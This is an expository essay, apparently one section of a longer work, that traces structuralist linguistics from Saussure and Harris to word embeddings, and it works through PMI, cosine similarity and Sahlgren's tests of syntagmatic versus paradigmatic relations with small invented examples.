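# From Saussure and Harris to token embeddings: does structuralist linguistics describe what embedding geometry captures?

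## What Saussure claimed, and what a word vector is

Structuralist linguistics defines a word by its relations to the other words of the same language rather than by the thing it names. Its founding text is *Course in General Linguistics* by the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1916, translated into English by Wade Baskin in 1959). A generation later, the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed sorting words by the surroundings in which they occur. His method led to the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Computer programs that represent words as lists of numbers, including today's language models, use this regularity. They give words of similar meaning similar lists, so one can picture a vocabulary as a cloud of points in which "dread" lies near "fear".

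Structuralists hold that meaning is a matter of relations, and the distances between points in an embedding are relations too. This similarity is not enough to show that structuralism describes what the embedding captures, because Saussure and Harris made several separate claims, some much bolder than others, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claims attributed to Saussure are partly a reconstruction. He taught three courses on general linguistics at Geneva, the last of which ended in 1911, but he never wrote the *Course in General Linguistics*. After his death, his colleagues Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye assembled it from students' notebooks because he had destroyed his own lecture drafts. They admitted in the preface that he would probably not have authorised the result.

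### The sign and its value

For Saussure, a linguistic sign, such as a word, joins a concept (the signified) to a sound-image (the signifier), which is the mental impression of a sound rather than the physical noise. Both parts are in the speaker's mind, and the thing the word refers to is not part of the sign. He rejects the common-sense view that a language is a list of names attached to things. Only convention joins the signifier to the signified. An ox is *boeuf* in French and *Ochs* in German, and neither sound suits the animal better than the other.

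Saussure also held that concepts do not exist before language. Without language, he thought, thought is a "vague, uncharted nebula", and the stream of possible sounds is just as shapeless. A language divides both at once, as scissors cut the front and back of a sheet of paper together. What a word stands for therefore depends on the boundaries of the words around it. This is the idea behind his term *value*, which means a word's worth within its language, as determined by the other words in the system.

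Saussure explains value with a coin. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one must know that it can be exchanged for a certain amount of bread and how it compares with a one-franc piece. Similarly, a word can be exchanged for an idea, which he calls its signification, and compared with other words. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can have the same signification but differ in value, because English also has *mutton*. Synonyms within a single language, such as *redouter* (dread), *craindre* (fear) and *avoir peur* (be afraid), limit one another. If *redouter* disappeared, its content would go to its competitors, and that alone would change the value of *craindre*.

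Joseph (2014), in *Saussure's Value(s)*, traces the notion of value behind the coin comparison to political economy. He points in particular to Henri Dameth, who taught the subject in the Geneva law faculty when Saussure was sitting in on courses there, and who defined value as the power of exchange that services have relative to one another. Joseph also notes a limit to the comparison. Economists deal with objects as well as concepts, whereas Saussure asks his readers to accept that signifieds are not objects but are also values, consisting only of the differences between them.

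This leads Saussure to his most famous claim, that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". A difference normally requires two things with qualities of their own, as a difference in height requires two heights, but Saussure denies that this holds in language. A French speaker can pronounce *r* in the throat, trill it with the tip of the tongue, or even make it sound like the *ch* of German *Bach*, and French listeners will still recognize the word. A German speaker can't pronounce *r* as *ch*, because German distinguishes the two. So a speech sound is defined by its differences from the other sounds of the language. Similarly, if a chess knight is lost, any object can replace it once the players agree to treat it as the knight. Saussure says the same of concepts, whose most exact characteristic is "being what the others are not".

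People who quote the famous sentence tend to leave out the qualification in the next paragraph. Saussure writes there that the thesis holds only for the signified and the signifier taken separately, and that "their combination is a positive fact". The combination is the pairing of a particular sound with a particular idea. He therefore calls two whole signs such as *father* and *mother* "distinct" rather than "different", and he calls the relation between them opposition.

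His own manuscripts support this qualification. Haßler, in *Arbitrariness and value of the linguistic sign*, collects passages from notes found in the Saussure family's garden house in 1996. In one of them, Saussure bases values on the general difference of signs, the general difference of significations, and the prior attribution of certain significations to certain signs, the last of which is positive. Another note, however, denies any serious difference between value, meaning and signification, a distinction the *Course* discusses for several pages. The distinction is still useful for discussing computer models, because a program given only text can at best learn how words relate to one another. It has no access to the pairing of a word with an idea in somebody's head, which Saussure calls positive.

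### Two kinds of relation

Saussure distinguishes two kinds of relations between words and illustrates them with a column in a building. The column is related to the beam it carries, and both are present in the building. If the column is Doric, it also brings to mind the Ionic and Corinthian styles, which the building may not contain. Similarly, a word has syntagmatic relations with the words before and after it in the chain of speech, as in *Dieu est bon* ("God is good"). These relations hold *in praesentia*, between items that are all present. A word also has associative relations, which hold *in absentia*, with absent words that speakers link to it in memory.

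His main example of association is the French noun *enseignement*, "teaching", around which he arranges four series of words.

| What the words share with *enseignement* | Saussure's examples | Could they replace it in a sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | *enseigner* (to teach), *enseignons* (we teach) | As a rule no, they are forms of a verb |
| Suffix | *changement* (change), *armement* (armament) | Grammatically yes, though the sense is quite different |
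| Meaning | *apprentissage* (apprenticeship), *éducation* (education) | Often yes |
| Sound | *justement* (precisely), *clément* (merciful) | No, one is an adverb and the other an adjective |

Baskin's English equivalent starts from *education*, which calls up *educate*, *training*, *vocation* and *lotion*. The sound series, which links *education* to *lotion*, is the weakest of the four. In a footnote, the editors call it rare and abnormal because the mind normally discards associations that interfere with understanding, and they cite puns as proof that it exists.

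As the right-hand column of the table shows, association in Saussure's sense is much wider than substitution. He does discuss substitution. A French speaker who says *marchons!* ("let's walk!") chooses it over *marche!* and *marchez!*, and also over *montons!* ("let's go up!"). But this is one use speakers make of associations, which have no fixed order and, in most cases, no fixed number. Almost anything that resembles a word in some respect may be associated with it.

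The two kinds of relation also depend on each other. *Défaire* ("undo") divides into *dé-* and *faire* only because speakers also know *déplacer* and *décoller*, which share *dé-*, and *refaire* and *contrefaire*, which share *faire*. Without those words, *défaire* would be a single unit with no parts to put in sequence. Saussure holds that the two relations differ in kind, but he never says that they are independent.

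### How "associative" became "paradigmatic"

Linguists today usually speak of syntagmatic and *paradigmatic* relations and credit Saussure with both terms. According to the reference entry *Paradigm (Paradigmatic)*, he never used "paradigmatic" as a technical term. It comes from the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev, who changed the concept as well as its name.

According to *Systématiser les associations* (Badir and Cigana, 2017), Hjelmslev objected to the "psychologism" of Saussure's theory. An associative series exists because the mind happens to connect its members, and Hjelmslev wanted a theory that referred to nothing outside language. He therefore replaced the series with the paradigm, a class whose members stand in an either-or relation. His illustration puts the French words *rat* and *mis* one above the other. Exchanging *r* with *m*, *a* with *i* and *t* with *s* gives eight different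 words, among them *ras* and *rit*. The three letters of *rat* occur together, while *r* and *m* form a paradigm because they are alternatives for the same place. Since this relation defines the class, the class is closed, whereas most of Saussure's series were open-ended.

The Russian linguist Roman Jakobson took a similar approach. He described the two axes as operations: a speaker selects each unit from a stock of possible substitutes and combines it with others in a chain. Badir and Cigana add that Jakobson rejected Saussure's view that grammarians arbitrarily choose the order of forms within an inflectional table, such as the cases of a Latin noun. Jakobson thought speakers share that organisation too.

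Mickus's *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* states the narrowed notion in the form most useful for computational work, defining a paradigm as the words that compete for the same position in a context. In "I am teaching", "teaching" competes with "writing" and "dancing" but not with "teacher", let alone "peach", though the last two could belong to one of Saussure's associative series.

The choice between Saussure's standard and Hjelmslev's matters for any test. If a program lists "teacher" and "taught" as the nearest neighbours of "teaching", it has found a valid associative series by Saussure's standard but made a mistake by Hjelmslev's.

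### From a corpus to a vector

On the computing side, the starting point is a corpus, a large collection of text. A program splits the text into units called tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Then, for every pair of words, it counts how often the two occur near each other, where "near" may mean within five words, in the same sentence, or in the same document. The result is a co-occurrence table, with one row per word and one column per neighbouring word.

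Raw counts are a poor guide, because "the" occurs near everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of finding word $w$ in a stretch of text, and $P(w,c)$ the probability of finding both $w$ and $c$. Take an invented corpus of 10,000 sentences, with "wolf" in 100 of them and "hungry" in 200. If the two words were independent, they would share $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$ sentences. Suppose that they in fact share 16. That is eight times the chance level, and since $2^3=8$, their PMI is 3. A PMI of zero means that the words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative one that they avoid each other. (A pair that never meets has no logarithm at all,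 so researchers commonly enter zero for it and for the negative values too.)

The next table does this for three words and four possible neighbours, again with invented figures. The number in parentheses is how many sentences contain that word, and each cell gives the number of sentences the two words share, followed by their PMI.

| | feel (500) | dog (200) | forest (200) | howl (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
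| hungry (200) | 80 → 3 | 16 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| thirsty (100) | 40 → 3 | 4 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| wolf (100) | 5 → 0 | 4 → 1 | 16 → 3 | 8 → 3 |

Each row of PMI values is a vector, which is just an ordered list of numbers: (3, 2, 0, 0) for "hungry", (3, 1, 0, 0) for "thirsty", (0, 1, 3, 3) for "wolf". One can treat the numbers as coordinates and draw each word as an arrow from the origin. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

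$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For "hungry" and "thirsty" it is $11/(\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{10})$, about 0.96. For "hungry" and "wolf" it is $2/(\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{19})$, about 0.13.

The same counts can be used to measure direct co-occurrence, with PMI, or shared neighbours, with cosine. "Hungry" and "wolf" have a high PMI, 3, because they occur together more often than chance, but a low cosine, because they otherwise occur with different words. If "hungry" and "thirsty" share two sentences in the invented corpus, which is the chance level, their PMI is 0, but their cosine is still close to 1 because both occur with "feel" and "dog".

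Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, connected these measurements to structuralism with the sentence "the wolf is hungry", in which "thirsty" could replace "hungry". On this account, a model built from direct co-occurrence contains syntagmatic relations, and a model built from shared neighbours contains paradigmatic ones. This turns a distinction about mental life into something one can count. Mickus accepts only half of this account. A model that predicts a missing word receives the surrounding words as its input, so the syntagmatic relations limit which words can fill the gap, and the model describes the set of competitors. The invented figures also leave out a practical difficulty: words that could replace each other often appear side by side, as in "hungry and thirsty".

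Real tables have many thousands of rows and columns, and most current programs never build one. Instead, they learn a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers for each token, called an embedding, in the course of predicting words from their surroundings. Unlike the columns of the table above, an embedding's coordinates have no names, so no single number corresponds to "forest". Rotating all the vectors together about the origin changes practically every number but leaves every cosine the same. If cosines are what matters, an embedding means little apart from its position among the others. This sounds a good deal like Saussure, which is probably the main reason the comparison keeps coming up.

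### The four claims

Saussure's *difference claim* is that a word's value consists only in its relations to and differences from other words. The contentious part is "only", since hardly anyone doubts that relations between words are informative. The claim would be supported if relations alone were enough to identify words, for instance if the vocabularies of two separately built sets of vectors could be matched by comparing distances within each set. It would be undermined if two words could swap places without changing the whole pattern of relations, even though speakers plainly meant different things by them. Saussure would still have a partial defence, since he counted the joining of sound and idea as positive, not merely a matter of difference.

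The *two-axes claim* is that these relations are of two distinct kinds, syntagmatic and associative (or, in the later version, paradigmatic). The claim gains support if direct co-occurrence and shared neighbours pick out different pairs of words and speakers recognise the difference. It loses support if both counts return much the same pairs, or if one set of vectors mixes the two kinds too thoroughly to separate. Interaction between the axes is not an objection, because Saussure himself described it in his discussion of *défaire*. Results may well depend on whether one tests his broad associative relation or Hjelmslev's narrow paradigm.

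The *correlation claim* comes from Harris, whom Sahlgren quotes as saying that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". It is the most modest of the four claims and the easiest to test. Researchers can ask people to rate how similar the words in many pairs are, compute the cosine for each pair, and check whether the two rankings agree. A few exceptions would not refute a correlation, but a whole class of words with very different meanings and nearly identical contexts would be a more serious problem. Opposites are the obvious candidates.

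The *closure claim* is that linguistic meaning can be described from inside language, without reference to the world. Harris thought a distributional account of a language could be complete without appealing to meaning. Sahlgren concludes that, if the structuralist assumptions are granted, distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning. Saussure's own text supports a weaker version, which excludes the things words refer to but keeps the concepts they express. A lasting gap between what text-trained vectors contain and what people know from seeing and touching would be evidence against closure, especially if adding images or other sensory data closed the gap. Success with text alone is harder to interpret, because the people who wrote the text could see and described much of what they saw. A program may therefore recover facts about the world from text because the world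 helped shape the text.

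## Harris's test: oculist, eye-doctor and lawyer

The correlation claim takes up barely two pages of Harris's seventeen-page *Distributional Structure* (1954), which is mostly about finding the units and classes of a language's grammar without asking what anything means. About halfway through, Harris considers what the same method might reveal about the meaning of words such as "oculist", an old term for an eye doctor.

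### Environment, selection and distribution

The method rests on three definitions. An *environment* of a word is an arrangement of other words, each in its own position, that forms an utterance with it. In the invented sentence "the oculist tested her eyes", the environment of "oculist" is "the ___ tested her eyes". A word's *selection* for a position is the set of words that occur with it in that position, such as the verbs that follow "oculist" in actual speech. Its *distribution* is the sum of all its environments. A co-occurrence table holds less information than a distribution, since it records that "wolf" and "hungry" share a sentence but not which came first.

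Harris had worked out the method in *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951), mainly for sounds and morphemes, the stems and endings that make up words. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, quote its basic rule: two items belong to the same element if the distribution of one is "in some sense the same as" that of the other. But a distribution consists of other elements, which the linguist hasn't identified yet either. Harris's answer is to identify all the elements at once, each relative to the rest, which is about as close as he comes to Saussure's claim about difference. Lenci (2008) quotes this answer at length in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*.

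It is hard to tell from meaning alone whether "persist" and "person" each have one part or two. Harris looks for other words that share their pieces. *Per-*, *con-*, *-sist* and *-tain* recombine in "consist", "resist", "pertain" and "contain", so he divides "persist" into two parts. The pieces of "person" don't recombine in this way, so he treats it as one part. Saussure divided *défaire* in much the same way.

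Harris thought that a linguist could state exactly how whole classes of elements combine. For individual members of a class, a linguist can only estimate probabilities from a sample, because not every adjective occurs with every noun. Harris accepted the common-sense explanation that people use the adjectives that make sense with a noun such as "doctor". But he thought a linguist could still look for patterns in the resulting utterances, whatever produced them. He expected, for example, that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions will differ.

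### The three nouns

Harris illustrates this by comparing "oculist" with "eye-doctor". He writes that as the collection of utterances grows, the two nouns turn up in almost the same environments. The exceptions are sentences such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name", or one about a man who doesn't know the professional titles and so doesn't realise that Burns, an oculist, could examine his eyes. If a linguist removes "oculist" from one of these sentences and asks speakers what could go there, they generally won't offer "eye-doctor", though they would for almost any other sentence.

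By contrast, many sentences take "oculist" but not "lawyer", such as "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years". Harris looks at how often such environments occur with each noun, or whether speakers offer "lawyer" when asked to replace "oculist" with any word they like. He notes that the sentence with "lawyer" might be true in some situation, but this doesn't affect the test. The linguist must not ask speakers for a word with the same meaning, because similarity of meaning is what the test is meant to measure.

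Harris then sets out what a linguist should conclude from each possible result.

| Environments of A and B | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical throughout | Free variants | Two pronunciations of "economics" |
| Almost the same, but A's always contain something that never occurs with B | Alternants of each other | "knive-", which needs the plural ending, and "knife" |
| Always different in some regular way | A relation based on that difference, such as dialect | "ain't goin'" and "am not going" |
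| Almost identical, except chiefly for sentences that contain both | Synonyms | "oculist" and "eye-doctor" |
| Some shared and some not | Different meanings | "oculist" and "lawyer" |
| Never the same | Different grammatical classes | "oculist" and "although" (not Harris's example) |

The scheme puts grammar and meaning on a single scale, with two pronunciations of one word at one end, words of different grammatical classes at the other, and differences of meaning in between. Harris adds that how much two words differ in meaning corresponds "roughly" to how much their environments differ. The difference in environments would depend on the ratio of different to shared environments, with some differences weighing more than others, but he gives no formula. Taken literally, the scheme would also make opposites such as "hot" and "cold" near-synonyms, because they fit many of the same sentences.

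Harris reports no counts for the three nouns, so his comparison is a prediction about what any large enough corpus would show. He knew that searching an ordinary corpus for rare sentences took too much work, so he proposed *eliciting* them, which means giving a speaker an opening to say the sentence if they ever naturally would. But a speaker who fills the gap in "I've had my eyes examined by the same ___" draws on what they know about eyes and the people who examine them. The answer therefore depends on meaning even though the linguist doesn't ask about it. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor" to Harris, was already unpersuaded by the example in 1954. He believed that nobody could establish distributional correlates of meaning differences.

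### What Harris did not claim

Harris's article is more cautious about reducing meaning to distribution than its sentence about correlation suggests on its own. He writes that if language has two planes, form and meaning, their structures "are not identical", though they are similar in various respects. A person's store of meanings changes over the years while their language stays fairly constant, and people have feelings that they can't readily express. Sound change, borrowing and forgotten metaphors can leave one form with several unrelated meanings. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) cites an example from *Methods in Structural Linguistics*. A speaker can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with an East European, so a shared environment doesn't guarantee a shared meaning.

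Because the two structures don't match, Harris forbids the linguist "occasional assists from meaning whenever the going is hard". A rough idea of a word's meaning may suggest where to divide it, but only distribution can confirm the division. He demonstrates this with Cherokee verb prefixes, whose translations are too complicated to show which part of a prefix means "I" and which means "you". He works out the component morphemes from their environments, and only then tries to give each an English gloss.

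Harris does allow inferences from distribution to meaning, but only partial ones. He says that a linguist can't list everything a word occurs with, or "define its meaning fully on the basis of these". In 1954, he holds that a language's distributional structure can be described completely without reference to meaning. The closure claim is stronger, and most of the support for it in Harris's work comes from later books. Sahlgren quotes *Mathematical Structures of Language* (1968), where Harris attributes the meanings that a linguistic structure carries entirely to the relations among its elements.

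In a 1991 book, Harris argued that linguistics, unlike other sciences, has no language outside its subject to describe it with, since even mathematical symbols need a definition in ordinary words. Lenci and Sahlgren take this to imply that the information in language can't be an encoding of some earlier mental representation. That conclusion seems too strong. Harris's argument shows that linguists must use words to describe words, but words could still get part of their meaning from what people see and do. Even in 1991, Harris wrote only of selection's "approximate conformity to meaning".

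### Bloomfield, Saussure and Firth

Harris names Saussure in a footnote, together with the Prague Circle of linguists and the Americans Edward Sapir and Leonard Bloomfield, and credits them with clarifying the study of a language as it stands at one time, independently of its history. The footnote doesn't mention value or difference. Sahlgren argues that Saussure's view of meaning as difference nevertheless underlies both Bloomfield's work and Harris's, though he agrees that Bloomfield was the more direct influence. Harris's rule about identifying all elements relative to one another does resemble Saussure's view, but the footnote is weak evidence that he borrowed from Saussure.

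Harris's debt to Bloomfield is easier to document, and so is his departure from him. In 1933 Bloomfield called the statement of meanings "the weak point in language study" and thought it would remain so until human knowledge had advanced a long way. He wrote that a linguist cannot tell from the structure of the morphemes "wolf", "fox" and "dog" how their meanings are related, and that this is a question for the zoologist. Harris agreed that linguists must not use meaning to explain form. But, as Lenci observes, he also reversed the direction of explanation and used similarity of distribution to explain similarity of meaning. Any program that places "wolf" near "fox" from text alone does what Bloomfield thought linguistics could not do.

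"You shall know a word by the company it keeps" is the slogan most often associated with Harris, but it comes from a 1957 paper by the British linguist J. R. Firth. Brunila and LaViolette reread both men closely and found two quite different theories. Firth did not hold the closure claim. His phrase concerned "meaning by collocation", the habitual pairing of words in text, which he considered only one of several kinds of meaning. He borrowed the idea of a "context of situation" from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. This context included the people taking part, what they said and did, the relevant objects and the effects of their words. His student T. F. Mitchell applied the idea to buying and selling in the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, and considered factors such as the traders' occupations, origins and schooling. Firth also recommended putting pictures next to definitions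 and lists of collocations.

Brunila and LaViolette also looked at when computer scientists began to cite the pair. Most of the 1990s papers that introduced word vectors mentioned neither of them. Harris's name became common only after word2vec, a 2013 program that learns vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. The ideas are old, but many engineers seem to have adopted their structuralist ancestry after the fact. Harris had little interest in listing everything that each element occurs with, as a co-occurrence table does, because he thought such a list yields no simple description of the language.

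### From grammatical classes to a hypothesis about meaning

According to Lenci and Sahlgren, Harris never explicitly formulated the distributional hypothesis. No single person seems to have made the step from grammatical classes to meaning. In 1950, the linguist Martin Joos had gone further than Harris by defining the linguist's meaning of a morpheme as the set of probabilities of its occurring with every other morpheme. Joos thus treated distribution as the meaning itself, while Harris speaks only of a correlation between them.

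Machine translation gave distributional comparison a practical use. In *Procedures for the Determination of Distributional Classes*, Harper (1961) used the term "distributional semantics" for work at the RAND Corporation on 250,000 words of Russian physics. The immediate problem was grammatical. A translation program needed to know which verbs and adjectives the Russian adverb *ochen'* ("very") can modify, since physicists don't write "very orthogonal". Harper hoped that lists of these words would grow into classes based on meaning. For example, physicists study particles but don't compute them, so the objects of "study" and "compute" would distinguish two verbs that a traditional classification might put together. He proposed giving each pair of verbs a number based on how many dependent words they shared.

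A shortage of data seriously limited the method. In 210,000 words of text, the Russian adjective for "sharp" occurred only 85 times in the combinations Harper was studying, with 33 different words. Harper's *Measurement of Similarity Between Nouns* applied the method to forty Russian nouns. For each pair, a program counted the adjectives and nouns that occurred with both in the same grammatical relations. Paul Garvin had stated the general assumption in 1962. He wrote that units with certain similarities of meaning also share certain similarities of environment, so a machine that groups units by environment should produce groups "of semantic interest".

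### Testing the correlation on people

Rubenstein and Goodenough turned the assumption into an experiment in *Contextual correlates of synonymy* (1965). They cited Harris's article and Joos's, but neither Saussure nor Firth. One half of the experiment measured similarity of meaning. According to ACL's *RG-65 Test Collection (State of the art)*, a page where computational linguists compare results, 51 people rated 65 pairs of nouns from 0 to 4, and the experimenters averaged the ratings for each pair.

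The other half measured context, as the proportion of words common to the contexts of both nouns. Suppose the sentences with "oculist" contain 200 different other words, the sentences with "eye-doctor" also contain 200, and 120 words are on both lists. The overlap is 60 per cent. Rubenstein and Goodenough defined "context" in several ways and found each time that the overlap depended on how similar the nouns were in meaning. But they concluded from the shape of the relationship that overlap was a reliable criterion only for picking out pairs very similar in meaning.

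Applied to Harris's nouns, this means that counting shared words could be expected to pick out "oculist" and "eye-doctor" as a pair. It could not be trusted to say whether "oculist" is closer to "lawyer" than to some unrelated noun. Harris's claim that the amount of meaning difference corresponds to the amount of difference in environments therefore passed its first test only at one end of the scale. (Researchers went on using the 65 pairs to grade their programs. The top entry in the ACL table, whose ranking of the pairs has a correlation of 0.92 with the human one, belongs to a method that relies on the dictionary Wiktionary, not on counting contexts.)

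*Contextual correlates of semantic similarity* (Miller and Charles, 1991) provided better evidence for the middle of the scale. They used noun pairs ranging from high to low similarity, 30 of them according to *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, a later set of ratings that includes the same pairs. Instead of counting shared words, they had people sort sentence contexts and measured how well the sorters could tell one noun's contexts from another's. The harder the contexts were to tell apart, the more similar in meaning people judged the nouns to be. The relationship was linear and held for two separate collections of sentences.

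The improvement may come from using human sorters instead of counting shared words. Two sentences can share most of their words and still suit different nouns, which a sorter will notice but a count won't reflect. If so, the result has the same limitation as Harris's eliciting, because it depends on the sorters understanding the sentences. Miller and Charles also confined their conclusion to averages, and to words from the same syntactic and semantic categories. The semantic restriction is a concession, because deciding that two words belong to the same semantic category requires knowing something about their meanings.

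Their result also leaves open whether contexts shape people's sense of what a word means or merely reflect it. Miller and Charles believed that contexts shape it. On their theory, Lenci explains, repeated encounters with a word build up a mental representation of the contexts it belongs in. Harris, whom Lenci describes as strongly opposed to psychological explanation, had proposed a method for linguists and no theory of the mind. The correlation fits Miller and Charles's theory, but it could also arise because people use two words in similar sentences when they already know that the words mean similar things.

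McDonald and Ramscar (2001), in *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*, tried to settle this by changing the contexts. They chose 20 words that students would half know, such as "samovar", and wrote two short paragraphs for each, using the word four times in both. One paragraph surrounded "samovar" with words typical of "urn", and the other with words typical of "kettle", such as "boiled", "blackened" and "electric". Each of the 48 participants read one of the paragraphs and then rated, from 1 to 7, how similar a samovar was to an urn or to a kettle. They rated it closer to a kettle after the kettle paragraph and closer to an urn after the urn paragraph, and the same pattern held across the 20 words.

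To rule out the possibility that the paragraphs only reminded readers of what they already knew about samovars, McDonald and Ramscar repeated the experiment with 20 new readers and invented words, replacing "samovar" with "balak", and got the same pattern. This is good evidence that a few contexts can change what people take a word to mean. It is weaker evidence that distribution alone caused the change, though McDonald and Ramscar say it was the only thing they varied. A paragraph in which Joe boils water in a blackened balak also describes a scene, and readers can use what they know about kettles to work out what a balak is.

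The experiments give strong support to the correlation claim for near-synonyms and, under Miller and Charles's restrictions, reasonable support for nouns further apart in meaning. They can't support the closure claim, because the participants already knew a good deal about the world. Sahlgren also objects that Harris didn't specify what kind of distributional information to collect or what kind of meaning difference it reflects. Rubenstein and Goodenough had no reason to prefer one definition of context, so they had to try several. Sahlgren's solution was to distinguish direct co-occurrence from shared neighbours.

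## Two ways of counting which words go together

Two well-known programs of the 1990s turned text into word vectors by counting different things. Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), which grew out of research on document search, started from a table of the documents in which each word occurred. The Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) started from a table of which words occurred within ten words of one another. Sahlgren argued that the two were not interchangeable, though researchers often treated them that way, because a table of documents captures which words occur together (syntagmatic relations), while a table of neighbouring words captures which words have the same neighbours (paradigmatic relations). He called this the refined distributional hypothesis.

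### Four texts of two words

Suppose a corpus contains only the texts "hungry wolf", "thirsty wolf", "hungry lion" and "thirsty lion". The document table has a column for each text.

| | hungry wolf | thirsty wolf | hungry lion | thirsty lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hungry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| thirsty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The word table has a column for each word and shows how many texts each pair shares.

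| | wolf | lion | hungry | thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hungry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| thirsty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell of the word table gives the direct co-occurrence of two words. "Wolf" and "hungry", for example, occur together once. Comparing whole rows shows whether two words share neighbours. The rows for "hungry" and "thirsty" are identical, so their cosine is 1 even though the words never occur together. The rows for "hungry" and "wolf" have no non-zero column in common, so their cosine is 0.

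In the document table, the same arithmetic gives the opposite ranking. "Hungry" and "wolf" have a cosine of $1/(\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}) = 0.5$, and "hungry" and "thirsty" have a cosine of 0, because multiplying two rows of this table column by column and adding the results gives the number of texts that contain both words. That number is also the matching cell of the word table, so if $D$ is the document table, the word table is $DD^{\top}$ with zeros on the diagonal. Comparing rows of $D$ therefore measures direct co-occurrence, which researchers call a first-order statistic, while comparing rows of the word table measures whether two words co-occur with the same third words, a second-order statistic.

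The example is tidier than real text in two ways. First, each word appears in half of the texts, so chance predicts that "wolf" and "hungry" occur together once, and their PMI is 0. Their count of 1 therefore shows that they can combine, but not that they do so more often than by chance. Second, no text contains two adjectives. Adding a fifth text, "hungry and thirsty", and ignoring the "and" raises the direct count for the two adjectives to 1, the same as for "hungry" and "wolf". The adjectives' cosine in the word table falls from 1 to 0.67, while the cosine of "hungry" and "wolf" rises from 0 to 0.41 because both now have "thirsty" as a neighbour.

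### Testing the split

Sahlgren (2006), in *The Word-Space Model*, the doctoral thesis behind his article, describes two earlier attempts to extract both relations from text. Schütze and Pedersen (1993) recorded the words to the left and right of each word separately, then compressed these records into two short vectors per word. To find paradigmatic pairs, they compared two words' left vectors or their right vectors. For example, "hungry" and "thirsty" both come before "wolf". To find syntagmatic pairs, they compared one word's left vector with another's right vector. They gave examples of pairs found this way but didn't evaluate the method systematically.

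Rapp (2002) used a separate technique for each relation. For paradigmatic pairs, he compared words' neighbours within a narrow window and tested the results on synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. For syntagmatic pairs, he used a log-likelihood ratio, a statistic that identifies words that occur together significantly more often than chance predicts. He tested these results on the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus, a collection of people's responses to prompt words. Rapp did not systematically compare the two techniques, so it is unclear whether each would have done worse on the other's test.

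Sahlgren built both kinds of table from the same text and ran the same tests on them. His main corpus, TASA, contains about 10.8 million words of English school texts, in sections of about 150 words. The columns of his document tables were either whole sections or single sentences. His word tables counted neighbours within a window of one to twenty words on each side. He reduced every word to its base form, so that "wolves" counted as "wolf", and left the tables uncompressed so that compression would not affect the comparison.

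He first checked whether the same words were close in both kinds of table. For each of 13,383 words, he listed the ten nearest neighbours in each table and counted the words on both lists. With a window of one word on each side, fewer than 2 per cent of the neighbours matched, and even with twenty words on each side, only about 10 per cent did. The section table and the sentence table shared 37 per cent of their neighbours, although a section is more than ten times as long as a sentence. The type of count seems to matter more than the amount of text it covers.

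His example is "knife". In the section table, its neighbours include "cut" and "blade", and also "Noni" and "Nimuk", the names of a boy and his dog in a story in which a knife is important. In a word table that counts two words on each side, they include "hammer", "shovel", "pencil" and "hat", and the two lists share only "spoon".

Noni and Nimuk suggest that the overlap may also be low because the document tables consist almost entirely of zeros, since most pairs of words never occur together in a short stretch of text. The average cosine between nearest neighbours was 0.23 in the section table and 0.08 in the sentence table, compared with more than 0.8 in the word tables. Many of the neighbours in the document tables are probably accidents of a few texts, which would lower the overlap. So the low overlap shows that the tables differ, but not that they differ in the way the refined hypothesis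 says.

Sahlgren needed tests that favour one relation or the other. The clearest test of paradigmatic relations was a set of 80 TOEFL questions, such as which of "sea", "location", "latitude" and "climate" means the same as "spot". The program chose the word with the highest cosine to the prompt. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and foreign applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5 per cent. Another test used part of speech, because Rapp had observed that words in a paradigmatic relation usually have the same part of speech. Sahlgren tested associations with norms from the University of South Florida, for which more than 6,000 people wrote down the first related word that came to mind when given a prompt. In response to "demon", 55 per cent wrote "devil" and 13 per cent wrote "evil". Sahlgren also used a large thesaurus, which he expected to mix the two relations.

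| Test | Best document table | Best word table |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym questions answered correctly | 67.5% | 75% |
| Ten nearest neighbours with the same part of speech | 53.4% | 72.9% |
| Nearest neighbours found in the association norms | 15.4% | 8.8% |
| Nearest neighbours found in the thesaurus | 10.4% | 7.8% |

The part-of-speech result fits the hypothesis well. The synonym result also fits, but the margin depends on the corpus. On TASA, the best word table answered 60 questions correctly and the best document table 48. On the British National Corpus, which is ten times larger, the scores were 58 and 54, so more text helped the document table nearly catch up. Sahlgren had also experimented with ignoring the most frequent words in the word tables, and he chose the cut-off that gave the best score on these same questions. The thesaurus result reverses if one looks only at each word's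 single nearest neighbour. (On a list of opposites, the two kinds of table tied under the stricter method of scoring.)

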